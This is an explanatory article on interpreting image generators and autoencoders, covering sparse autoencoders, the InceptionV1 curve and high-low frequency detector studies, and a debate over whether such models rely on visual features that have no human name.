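# Interpreting image generators and autoencoders when their visual features have no names

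## What are image generators and autoencoders, and what is a feature inside one?

Image generators are neural networks that produce pictures from random noise, sometimes with a written prompt. Image autoencoders are neural networks that compress a picture into a short code and rebuild the picture from it. Interpretability is the study of which visual properties such networks represent, which parts represent them, and how those representations affect the output.

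Many of the methods for interpreting vision models come from work on image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into named classes. Researchers found many features inside classifiers that they could name after parts of the objects in those classes, such as floppy ears and wheels. A generator or an autoencoder can learn from pictures without sorting them, and much of the visual structure it relies on may have no name. An interpreter then has to find an unnamed property, show it to someone else, and check that the network uses it.

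### What each model learns to do

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a list its developers fixed in advance. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a study of a classifier called GoogLeNet, describes these scores as the evidence for each class. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. During training, an algorithm compares the probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the network's weights to make the correct class more probable, so every adjustment depends on the list of named classes.

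An image autoencoder has an encoder E, which turns a picture x into a latent code z = E(x), and a decoder D, which turns the code back into a picture D(z). Training reduces the reconstruction error, a measure of how far D(z) is from x. The simplest measure is the squared difference between the two pictures, summed over pixels. The code is usually much smaller than x, so that the network can't just copy the picture. The autoencoders in two widely used generators, Stable Diffusion and FLUX, shrink height and width by a factor of eight (Bradbury and Zhong, 2025, *Your Latent Mask is Wrong*). A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 numbers, and its code in early Stable Diffusion holds four numbers at each of 64 by 64 positions, or 16,384 in all, a forty-eighth as many. Training on pixel error alone tends to give blurry results, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution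 Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained their autoencoder using a perceptual measure of difference and a second network that judges small patches for realism.

That second network is an idea from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN consists of a generator G, which maps a list of random numbers z to a picture G(z), and a discriminator D, which outputs the probability that a picture came from the training data and not from G. (The letters are conventional; this D is not a decoder, and this z is noise, not the code of any picture.) The two networks train against each other on one quantity:

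min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E[…] means the average, over real pictures x in the left-hand term and over random inputs z in the right-hand one. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator's weights to raise the quantity, by separating real pictures from generated ones, and adjusting the generator's weights to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the discriminator to police and the generator to counterfeiters. They prove that, with unlimited capacity, the game's optimum is reached when generated pictures follow the same distribution as real ones and D outputs one half for everything. In this original form, the generator receives no labels, only information about how the discriminator's output would change if the picture changed.

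Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, combine an autoencoder with a diffusion model. A diffusion model turns noise into a picture by removing the noise over many time steps, and a latent diffusion model does this on the autoencoder's code instead of on pixels. The aim was to reduce computation. Most of the bits in a digital picture describe detail too fine to notice, and Rombach and colleagues put the training time for the strongest pixel-based diffusion models at 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor.

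Training a latent diffusion model goes like this. The encoder turns a training picture into its code z. The algorithm picks a time step t at random and mixes noise into the code:

z_t = √a_t · z + √(1 − a_t) · ε

ε is random noise of the same shape as z, and a_t is a number that falls from nearly 1 at the first time step to nearly 0 at the last. When a_t is 0.25, the mixture z_t is 0.5 times the original code plus 0.87 times the noise. The network receives z_t and t and is trained to predict ε, with the squared distance between its output and ε as the error. To generate a picture, the algorithm starts from pure noise at the last time step, runs the network, removes part of the predicted noise, and repeats. The decoder then turns the finished code into pixels in a single pass. FLUX's network instead predicts a velocity from noise towards a code, but FLUX also turns noise into a code and then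 decodes the code into a picture.

In a text-to-image model, a text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors. At several depths of the denoising network, each position in the picture takes in a weighted mix of those vectors, an operation called cross-attention. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the denoising network of Stable Diffusion has about 860 million adjustable weights and the text encoder has 123 million. The denoising network uses the words to help predict the noise, but no part of its training error measures whether it can name what is in the picture.

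### Activations, units and directions

All these networks compute in layers, and an activation is the number, or list of numbers, that some part of the network computes for a given input. In an image model, a layer's activation usually forms a grid, with a list of d numbers at every position. A diffusion model runs the same network at every time step, so each layer produces a new grid each time. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the activation at one position as a trajectory over the whole run. Coarse structure in the picture settles early in the run and detail settles late, so the same part of the network may matter for different reasons at different time steps.

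A unit is a single neuron or channel. A channel is one of the d numbers, taken at every position of the grid. Training doesn't force each unit to represent one visual property, but units are a natural place to start interpretation because the architecture already defines them.

The d numbers in the activation can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis for each unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units, and how far the activation extends along the direction measures how strongly that combination is present. A feature is a visual property that the network represents, and researchers usually model it as such a direction. A single unit can also be a feature, when the direction lies along its axis. In *Zoom In*, an essay on reading the internals of the classifier InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reserve the phrase "meaningful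 feature" for one that responds to an "articulable property of the input", such as a curve or a floppy ear. Unnamed features fit that definition poorly, since they are features that people can recognise when they see them, or that the model demonstrably uses, but for which no standard word exists.

Units often don't correspond to single features. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and the standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Pictures optimized to excite this neuron contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car bodies, with no common element, so Olah and colleagues reject the idea that it detects some subtle look that cats and cars share. Polysemantic units also make connections hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between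 them stands for 25 possible relations.

Their explanation is superposition, in which a network spreads one feature over many units that mostly detect other things. In one layer of InceptionV1, they found a neuron that detects cars from wheels below and windows above. The next layer has no separate car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This can help because a space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles but for vastly more at nearly right angles. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still tell them apart.

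Generators also have units like this, although they can be harder to identify. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, optimized inputs for single channels in one layer of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model. One channel produced a mix of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, and the dataset pictures that activated it most showed dogs, cats and bears. They count the channel as polysemantic, but someone who thinks of "animal" as a single category could say it has one broad meaning. Whether things count as unrelated depends partly on the observer's vocabulary, so it can be hard to tell a polysemantic channel from one that responds to a single property with no name.

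Units are still useful. *Feature Visualization* reports from experience that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than the axes of single units do. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that one class of neurons gives as sparse a description of a language model's computation as a sparse autoencoder does, which is the main alternative to using units.

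### Rewriting an activation as a sum of a few directions

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained to rewrite another model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Despite the name it has little to do with an image autoencoder. An image autoencoder takes in a picture and makes a shorter code, whereas an SAE takes in an activation and makes a list that is usually longer than the activation and consists mostly of zeros. For an activation x, two equations define it:

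h = S(W_enc x + b_enc)

x_rec = W_dec h + b_dec

The SAE learns the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec. The operation S sets most entries to zero, for example by keeping only the few largest. Training makes the squared distance between x and x_rec small while keeping h sparse. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of h measures how much of that direction x contains. An SAE feature is one such direction together with its activation on each input.

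Take a layer with three units and a dictionary of six directions, all of length 1. Let the offsets be zero, let the encoder score each direction by its overlap with x (multiply entry by entry and add), and let S keep the two largest scores. For the activation x = (6, 8, 9) the SAE computes:

| Direction | Entries | Score | Entry of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | (1, 0, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| d2 | (0, 1, 0) | 8 | 0 |
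| d3 | (0, 0, 1) | 9 | 9 |
| d4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| d5 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| d6 | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | −0.6 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 9·d3 + 10·d4 = (0, 0, 9) + (6, 8, 0) = (6, 8, 9), which is exact. Direction d3 coincides with the third unit, so this feature corresponds to a single unit. Direction d4 is a blend of the first two units, so anyone who inspected units one at a time would miss it. The first unit is polysemantic, because it has a positive entry in four of the six directions and a high reading on it could come from any of those four features.

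The same activation also equals 6·d1 + 8·d2 + 9·d3. The SAE returns the shorter sum only because it is designed to favour short sums, which is one reason people doubt that SAE features belong to the model. Real SAEs are larger and less exact than this example. Yeung and colleagues trained one on activation trajectories from Stable Diffusion 1.5. It had 3,840 directions, used about 50 at a time, and recovered 58 per cent of the variance in the activations.

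### Finding, showing, naming and proving

Researchers often use four procedures to study single features. They collect top-activating images, the pictures in a dataset on which a feature is most active. Feature visualization uses optimization to make a new image, starting from noise or a plausible picture and changing it step by step until the feature responds strongly. Steering adds the feature's direction d to the activation x during generation, replacing x with x + λd, where λ sets the strength, and the researcher looks at what changes in the picture. In the example above, steering along d4 with λ = 5 turns (6, 8, 9) into (9, 12, 9). Ablation removes a unit or feature during a run to see what is lost. Removing the d4 part of (6, 8, 9) leaves (0, 0, 9).

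*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three tasks, which are decomposing it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. When features may have no name, describing a feature becomes two tasks, showing it and naming it. The resulting four tasks are easy to confuse.

Finding a feature means picking out a unit or direction as a candidate, which an SAE does without using any words. Sharkey and colleagues contrast this approach, which starts from the network's components, with concept-based interpretability, which starts from proposed concepts and looks for components that match them. When those concepts form a fixed list of names, called a concept vocabulary, the search cannot find a property that isn't on the list.

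Showing a feature means giving other people enough to see the property for themselves. Top-activating images do this with real pictures, but anything those pictures have in common could explain the activation. Feature visualization helps to separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it, but unless the researcher constrains the optimization, it tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the feature without showing anything recognizable. A strong activation doesn't guarantee a readable image. Szokalski and Modrzejewski drove their animal-parts channel to an activation of 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal operation, and the image was still a jumble.

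Naming a feature means attaching a word or phrase to what people have seen. The name is a prediction about which new pictures will activate the feature, and it can be wrong even when the feature has been shown clearly. For example, the cat-and-car neuron is easy to show, but calling it a "cat detector" would mislead anyone who relied on the name, because the neuron also responds to cars.

Proving that the model uses a feature requires an intervention, because a direction can track a visible property that later layers don't use. Steering pushes the activation along the direction, sometimes much further than it would normally go, and can show that later layers respond. It does not show what activates the feature. Ablation is closer to ordinary use because it removes something the model computed on its own. If removing the feature changes the image, the model was using it, even if no one can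 name the feature.

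## Why could researchers name the features of image classifiers?

Researchers could name the features of image classifiers partly because of what classifiers learn to do. A network that has to tell a hundred kinds of dog apart benefits from detecting the differences between them, and people already have words for most of those differences. But the labels can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier features that researchers understand best are curves, which aren't on any list of classes.

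### The Circuits work on InceptionV1

Most of the evidence comes from one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. It won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet challenge, according to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the challenge uses 1,000 classes. The network's main layers are, in order, 3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b.

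In the online journal *Distill*, *Feature Visualization* used pictures to show what excites single neurons, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) combined such pictures with estimates of how much each neuron affects the output. In March 2020 Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, built on this work by proposing to study individual neurons and the weights between them much as biologists study cells. They defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They made three claims, which they called speculative: networks consist of understandable features, the circuits joining those features are also understandable, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. Their essay introduced the Circuits thread, a series of articles.

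The researchers who named these features were arguing against sceptics. Some sceptics held that classifiers rely mainly on texture or on patterns too subtle for people to see, and that people who found meaning in individual neurons had been mistaken. InceptionV1 was a favourable model for arguing the opposite. The 2018 article used it because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though the authors did not yet know why.

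### How dog breeds reward a floppy-ear detector

About a hundred of the ImageNet classes are dog breeds. Suppose that during training the network is given a photograph of a Labrador and assigns too much probability to a breed with upright ears. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Any unit that responds differently to the two breeds can help, and their ear shapes are visibly different in many photographs. Weights that make a unit respond to floppy ears therefore reduce the error on many pictures, although none of the pictures is labeled with ear shape.

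*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates how much such a unit contributes to a class by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the class score rises with that activation. If a floppy-ear unit had an activation of 3 and the Labrador score rose by 0.5 for each increase of 1 in activation, the contribution would be 1.5. Because softmax uses exponentials, adding 1.5 to the Labrador score would multiply the odds of "Labrador" against any class whose score stayed the same by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The method treats the network as linear, and the article's authors suspected that no existing method of this kind was quite right.

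Researchers could use the name "floppy ear" because people had been describing dogs for centuries. But the name doesn't distinguish between InceptionV1's several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ slightly in how droopy and how long the ears are and in what surrounds them.

### How the network assembles a dog head

The units in one layer affect the units in the next through small grids of weights. Each entry in a grid gives the effect of the earlier unit at one relative position: a positive weight raises the later unit's activation and a negative weight lowers it. Researchers can therefore see which parts a unit responds to and also where those parts have to be. By examining these grids, Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 detects a dog's head from either side:

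1. Units that respond to dog parts, such as snouts and fur, feed two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways run side by side for three layers.
2. At each step, units in the left-facing pathway inhibit those in the right-facing pathway, and the reverse. This sharpens the contrast between the two.
3. The grids also encode position. A unit for a head with a neck receives positive weights from head detectors only on the side where the head should be.
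4. Later units receive positive weights from both pathways and respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. For the two orientations, the positive weights extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts arrive at the same point.

The network could have used a cruder method, adding up evidence for eyes, fur and a snout wherever they appeared. It does have some direct connections from the part detectors to the later head detectors, so the two pathways are only part of the mechanism. When the essay came out, the researchers had not yet tested their account by editing the weights.

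Image classifiers are trained to give a Labrador the same label whether it faces left or right. The labels don't specify the steps this circuit uses to do that, but people could name the steps because "left", "snout" and "neck" are ordinary words.

### Seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors

The most thorough case for a named feature concerns ten neurons in layer 3b. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argued in *Curve Detectors* that each neuron responds to curves in a particular orientation. Olah and colleagues had earlier set out seven kinds of evidence for this and recommended them as a general way to test what a feature detects.

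The researchers first used feature visualization, which meant optimizing an image to excite one of these neurons. The resulting images always contained curves, even when the researchers rewarded the optimizer for making varied images. This is evidence that curves cause the neurons to activate.

The second kind of evidence came from real photographs. Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated one of the neurons. The pictures that activated it strongly nearly all contained curves in the right orientation, while weaker activations corresponded to flatter or broken curves. Many of the top pictures showed clocks, so the researchers checked whether the neuron was responding to clocks or to the curves in them. They visualized which features in the previous layer had driven the activation and found the curves.

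Sceptics could also find some support in the photographs. Strong activations are rare, and across the dataset most pictures that Cammarata would have labelled as curves seem to activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The researchers partly attributed this to labelling errors. When they weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total.

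For a more controlled test, the researchers drew synthetic curves of many orientations and radii. The best of them raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Colour and brightness made little difference, but tiny changes in orientation or radius sometimes changed the activation a lot, so the detectors are fragile.

In the fourth test, the researchers rotated photographs. As one neuron's activation fell, the activation of the neuron tuned to the next orientation rose. Together, the ten neurons cover most of the circle of orientations, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other neurons, which the researchers called double curve detectors, partly fill these gaps by responding to curves in two very different orientations.

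The other three kinds of evidence depend on the weights. Simpler curve detectors in the previous layer excite each curve detector at positions along its preferred curve, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it. Units in the next layer combine the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. Finally, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following their account of the algorithm. These handmade neurons responded much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations.

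Together, these tests make it hard to argue that the neurons detect something that merely accompanies curves. The researchers acknowledged that the tests don't rule out a rare second trigger. The name is also incomplete, because the neurons respond a little more when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve. The researchers called this effect "combing" and offered several explanations without favouring any.

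### A feature that was on nobody's list

The word "curve" came from geometry rather than from ImageNet's labels, which *Curve Detectors* describes as "many levels of abstraction removed from curves". But anyone might expect a vision system to detect curves, and neuroscientists had already found cells in animals that respond to them. A feature that nobody expected is a harder test of whether labels supply the names.

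*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) described fifteen neurons in layer 3a that respond where an area of high spatial frequency lies next to an area of low spatial frequency. Spatial frequency measures how rapidly an image varies from place to place, so it is high in fur and wire mesh and low in an out-of-focus wall. The researchers came across these neurons while going through the early layers neuron by neuron. The photographs that activated one of them most strongly included a microphone's latticework and a hummingbird's head feathers, both against blurred backgrounds. It also responded to an MP3 player where brushed metal met a shiny screen. Some of the top pictures had no object boundary where the texture changed, so "boundary detector" would have been the wrong name.

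To check their description, the researchers generated images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, varying the angle and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle. This selectivity comes from the weights connecting each detector to two groups of earlier neurons, one that responds to fine texture at any angle and one that responds to smooth areas. The weights from the fine-texture group are positive on one side of the detector and negative on the other, and the signs are reversed for the smooth group. Rotating this arrangement gives a detector for another angle.

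Later layers use the result mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the twenty neurons in layer 3b with the largest weights from these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries, and many of the later units respond in much the same way whichever side has the finer detail. This makes sense because photographs often show a sharp subject against a blurred background. Photographers call the look of that blur "bokeh", but the word doesn't describe the contrast between blurred and sharp.

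These features had no name until the Circuits researchers made one up to describe what activates the neurons. Olah and colleagues admitted that the detectors had confused them at first. They were able to choose a good name after working through a sequence of images, tests and weights. ImageNet's labels did not contribute directly to the name.

Researchers have also found curve detectors in networks trained on a different set of classes, the kinds of scene labelled in the Places dataset. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports some candidate high-low frequency detectors in a network trained on Places. Olah and colleagues called their comparisons between networks anecdotal, but we would expect these findings if early features depend more on what photographs look like than on which classes people chose.

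### Where the class list helps

The class list matters more in later layers. An appendix to *Feature Visualization* gives examples from each layer of InceptionV1:

| Layer | What some of its units respond to |
|---|---|
| 3a, 3b | Local textures |
| 4a | Bookshelves, dog eyes |
| 4b | Trees, billiard balls |
| 4c | Palm trees, wheels, dogs on leashes |
| 4d | Dog snouts, primates |
| 4e | Turtle shells, cat fur, sombreros |
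| 5a | Candles, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| 5b | Mostly nothing that people can recognise as an idea |

Sombreros and traffic lights are ImageNet classes, and snouts and wheels are parts of things in other classes. In the early layers, researchers take names from geometry and optics or have to coin them. Layer 4a lies in between. The photographs that activate one of its neurons show the tops of cups and pans from an angle, but without those photographs the neuron looks like an odd curve detector with two extra preferred angles. *Curve Detectors* treats the choice between "curve" and "cup" as a judgement call.

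The table also shows that features don't get steadily easier to name towards the output. Many units in 3b have no simple geometric description and are not yet specific to any object. Some seem to be early forms of detectors for animal body parts but still respond to much else. From 4d onwards, more neurons respond to several unrelated things, and 5b, the last of these layers before the class scores, is the hardest to interpret. The label list is therefore most useful in the middle and later layers, but it provides names for only some of the units there.

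Sometimes people can recognise a visual feature that their language has no word for. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of the column of shimmering light where the sun strikes rippling water, which most people would recognise at once but which has no common name in English. It suggests using example images instead of words as symbols for features, and warns that a network might also learn abstractions that look alien to people.

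### Features hidden by the choice of units

Olah and colleagues knew in 2020 that polysemantic neurons limited their approach, and hoped someone would find a way to separate the mixed features. SAEs offered a way in 2024, when Gorton trained them on five early layers of the network in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, using dictionaries with two to eight times as many directions as units.

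Some of the resulting SAE features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at angles where no neuron did, filling several of the gaps. The network had already represented those angles, but as blends of several neurons. Gorton tested the features with the same kind of synthetic curves that the earlier researchers had used.

The SAEs also split some hard-to-name neurons into separate features. One early neuron that the Circuits researchers could not categorise broke down into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and certain edge-like patterns. Another, which responded to boundaries and most strongly to those with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

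A double curve detector split less cleanly, into two single curve features and a third feature that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on using many features at once. The double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the single curves rose. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the method's results depended on a setting the researcher chose.

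Gorton called the work a very early report, and it offered examples rather than the systematic survey that would be needed. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied SAEs to layers 4a to 4e and gave examples of related features gathering in the same branch, one of the parallel paths in each layer. Even so, Gorton's examples change how one should understand the failures of 2020. Some neurons had seemed nameless because they mixed several features that could each be described well, though there may have been no description for others.

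### What happens when every answer has to be a class

A fixed list of classes can also give a name to something that none of them describes. The emoji logit lens, a technique from 2024, shows this. It works on vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and compute a list of numbers for each one. To classify the picture, the network normally applies its final step to one extra position that gathers information from all the patches. The lens applies that step to each patch separately, at any chosen layer, and displays the highest-scoring of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as an emoji.

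The results are often good. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the method labels the patches on the cat "cat" and those on the toilet "toilet", although nobody trained the network to label patches. The answer develops through the layers, with the animal labelled "dog" just before the network's ninth block and "cat" just before the tenth.

The lens displays whichever ImageNet class scores highest, and it cannot indicate that none of them fits. It labels patches showing children "abaya", a loose robe worn by some Muslim women. ImageNet has no class for children, so no available label was correct, though the lens's developer suspected that the children's ethnicity also played a part. The lens labels the centre of a green apple "bagel", possibly because the final step, which was trained on the extra position, works badly on some patches.

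A language model that chooses its own words isn't limited to a fixed list, but it can still describe a familiar subject instead of what the feature represents. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, compared two automatic ways of naming SAE features in the vision parts of two recent models. One gave a language model the top-activating images. The other, steering, added the feature's direction while the vision part processed a blank white picture, then asked the language model what it saw. The researchers examined the 300 features in each model on which the two methods' scores differed most. When the top images came with heat maps of where the feature was active, 125 descriptions of background turned into descriptions of animals. Hiding everything outside the active area cut this to 23 in one model and 19 in the other. Because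 these were the most divergent cases, the figures don't give an overall error rate. In one example, the top images led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of thin, intertwining branches with small dark berries.

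## Why might image generators rely on features that have no name?

A commenter on *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph and Nanda, 2024), an Alignment Forum post, argued that interpretability researchers should spend more time on image generators and image autoencoders. The commenter said these models are practical to study because they are small for what they can do and researchers know exactly what an autoencoder's output should be. The commenter also said that people have few ready-made concepts for the visual structure these models use, and thought that working without familiar concepts would teach researchers something about language models too.

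### The argument and its premises

Someone interpreting a classifier can tell from its list of classes what kinds of feature to expect, but generators and autoencoders have no such list.

The missing list would matter less if people had already analysed how to make pictures. Grammarians have named the parts of a sentence and programmers the parts of a program, so anyone who studies a language model has plenty of concepts to look for. The commenter's second premise is that people make pictures but have not "theorized" the process to the same extent.

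The commenter notes that visual artists, photographers, lighting experts and vision scientists have words for parts of the task. But few people know all of these vocabularies, and they don't fit together into a single scheme. The commenter expects that even combined, they cover little of what a generator has to get right.

The last premise comes from the commenter's experience of prompting image generators. Looking at the results, the commenter kept wanting to say "ooh, it knows how to do that, and that!" but couldn't say what each "that" was.

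The commenter concludes that image tasks involve a larger share of useful but nameless concepts than language tasks do. Because this is a comparison, it would not be refuted by a few named features in an image generator or a few nameless ones in a language model. Only the last premise is an observation, and it comes from one person.

### Frobnoloids

The commenter invented "frobnoloid" for a type of thing that has no standard name but that a model identifies because doing so is useful. The commenter doesn't explain its origin, but the word resembles *frobnitz*, old programmers' slang for an unspecified object.

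One complaint about research on language models is that researchers look for circuits for concepts they already have. In one well-known line of work, they looked for the circuit that performs "indirect object identification". Given the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and "indirect object" is the grammatical term for Mary's role. Nobody sets out to find a circuit for "frobnoloid identification", because "frobnoloid" is a made-up word for a concept that nobody has beforehand.

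The commenter sees a similar bias in work with SAEs. Researchers look for "interpretable" features, but a feature seems to count as interpretable largely when it matches a concept people already had. A feature with a clear but unfamiliar pattern gets a lower rating. When a model's computation doesn't break down into familiar parts, researchers are tempted to blame their method or call the model's behaviour bizarre.

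This complaint has some support, including Olah and colleagues' definition of a meaningful feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines concepts more broadly, so that they "need not admit a natural human description". It reports that most researchers still study concepts people readily understand, and that work on the others "remains underexplored". But with SAEs, the bias enters only after training, when people choose which features to study and decide which ones make sense.

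### Three ways to lack a name

Some features have names that only experts know. Albedo, for example, is the fraction of light that a surface reflects. In a simple model, the brightness of a point in a picture is its albedo multiplied by its shading, the amount of light that reaches it. A white shirt with an albedo of 0.8 and shading of 0.25 has a brightness of 0.2, and so does a dark grey shirt with an albedo of 0.2 in full light (shading of 1.0). People can usually tell which shirt is white, although few know the word "albedo".

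A generator can also represent albedo. *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (2023) studied StyleGAN, a GAN that produces realistic photographs. The researchers searched for one direction that would turn a generated picture into a map of its albedo and another that would turn it into a map of its shading. The product of the two maps matched the original picture more closely than the product of the maps from a leading network designed for this task. StyleGAN had learned without albedo labels, but the researchers guided their search with a network that estimates albedo, so they could find this feature because experts had already defined it.

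Other features have no single word, but a phrase is enough to identify them. Anyone who reads "the pale rectangle on a wall where a picture used to hang" can pick out new examples. High-low frequency detectors were similar until researchers coined a term for them. An interpreter can write descriptions of features like these instead of choosing labels from a list.

The features hardest to name are those that people can recognise but barely describe. Someone who knows a family well may spot a cousin in a crowd by a look that many of its members share. A stranger told to look for a long nose and heavy eyelids couldn't do the same, because many unrelated people have both. If a face generator represented this look as a direction, a researcher could show it to others with a row of pictures but would struggle to write a useful caption.

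In all three cases, people can recognise the property. A network might also use properties that people can't recognise even with help. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses C_M for the set of concepts a machine uses and C_H for the set people have. Some concepts in C_M but not in C_H become understandable with effort or a good explanation. The paper calls only those that remain effectively untranslatable "alien concepts", and argues that interpretability depends on the conjecture that few or none of them are vital to a model's behaviour. The commenter's experience with generated pictures doesn't show whether alien concepts exist, because the commenter did recognise the structure.

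### How well do the premises hold up?

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 show that the contrast with classifiers is weaker than the argument implies. Classifiers can also rely on things with ordinary names that nobody would expect from the label. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them.

People have also analysed parts of the picture-making task in detail. According to *Authoring image decompositions with generative models* (2016), separating albedo from shading is a classical problem in computer vision. If I is brightness, A is albedo and S is shading, then:

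I = A × S, and therefore log I = log A + log S

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to work with, but there are still two unknowns for every known value. Before neural networks, researchers dealt with this by writing assumptions by hand about what albedo and shading usually look like. According to the paper, every shading model simple enough to run backwards, from picture to shape, is physically incorrect. So people have a simplified theory of light and surfaces, but much less theory about how fur parts or how leaves overlap in a hedge, which a generator also has to draw.

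Even a good theory of a task does not guarantee that an interpreter will know what to look for. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The task is very well understood, and a person would add the numbers in the usual way, but a small network learned to use a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. Mathematicians already had names for every part of the solution, but the names came from a branch of mathematics that few people would associate with simple addition.

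The scattering of visual vocabulary across trades is partly a practical problem. A research team could include a painter and a lighting designer, or use a language model whose training text covers both trades. More importantly, the commenter claims that all these vocabularies together would still leave most of the structure unnamed, but does not estimate how much they would cover. Such an estimate would require a list of a generator's features compiled without relying on any vocabulary.

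The commenter acknowledged that someone trained in art or optics might easily name the nameless structure, but doubted that this was the whole explanation. The albedo example shows that lack of training must be part of it, since most viewers have no name for that feature but vision scientists do. Researchers could estimate how much this explains by showing the same pictures to specialists and counting how many properties they name consistently. Nobody in the thread reports having tried this.

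Viewers could see far more structure in generated pictures than they can name, even if every feature inside the generator had a name. Suppose a generator had only twenty features, each with an ordinary name and each either present or absent. They could combine in 2^20 (1,048,576) ways, and no language has a word for each combination. Seeing unnamed structure in the pictures is therefore a reason to look for unnamed features inside the model, but it isn't evidence that the model has them.

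### Why language leaves so much out

Joseph, then a doctoral student at the Mila research institute, replied to the commenter with a broader version of the argument. She described language as an abstraction layer on top of perception, one shaped by culture and social norms. English is one way of dividing up what people see, and other divisions could be just as coherent. She asked how many ways there are to describe a bowl of fruit on a table in English. She then extended the question to every human language, including any that lack the concepts of fruit or bowls, and finally to every possible language.

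She also gave examples of people extending their vocabulary when they need finer distinctions. Wine tasters talk about "bouquet" and "mouth-feel", and make-up artists about "contouring" and "cutting the crease". These examples support both sides of the debate, because they show that ordinary language misses distinctions some people can learn to see, but also that people can name such distinctions once they have a reason to discuss them.

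*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which proposes coining new words for what models represent, argues that a word survives only if it applies in enough situations for people to keep using it and still conveys something. Such a word has to ignore a lot of detail, but it can't apply to everything. A word for the look of one particular family would be informative, but hardly anyone outside the family's circle would need it.

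An image autoencoder is trained to rebuild pictures, whereas speakers keep the words that help them communicate. If the autoencoder draws the texture of a wall incorrectly, its reconstruction error rises whether or not anyone would ever mention the texture. Its capacity is limited, so it too benefits from properties that recur across many pictures. These properties should match existing words for things that people often both see and discuss, such as faces and furniture, and diverge from them where a detail is common in pictures but rare in conversation. This makes the commenter's conclusion more plausible than the original premises do, though it remains a prediction until someone finds such features.

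Joseph described her points as intuitions she had not yet formalised. Some ways of dividing up the visual world may fit it better than others, which is one reason to doubt the most sweeping version of these points. Curve detectors recur in networks with different class lists, which would be surprising if a network could divide up pictures in any way.

### Do captions supply the missing words?

Text-to-image models learn from pictures with captions, and words influence what they draw, but this doesn't necessarily give their visual features a human vocabulary. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), researchers trained an SAE on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, using the vector for each word or piece of a word as a separate example. They then adjusted single SAE features before passing the vectors to the denoising network, to steer the picture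 towards the attribute each feature represented. These features come from the text encoder, which receives only text, so the experiment doesn't reveal which features the denoising network uses when it turns the instruction into a picture.

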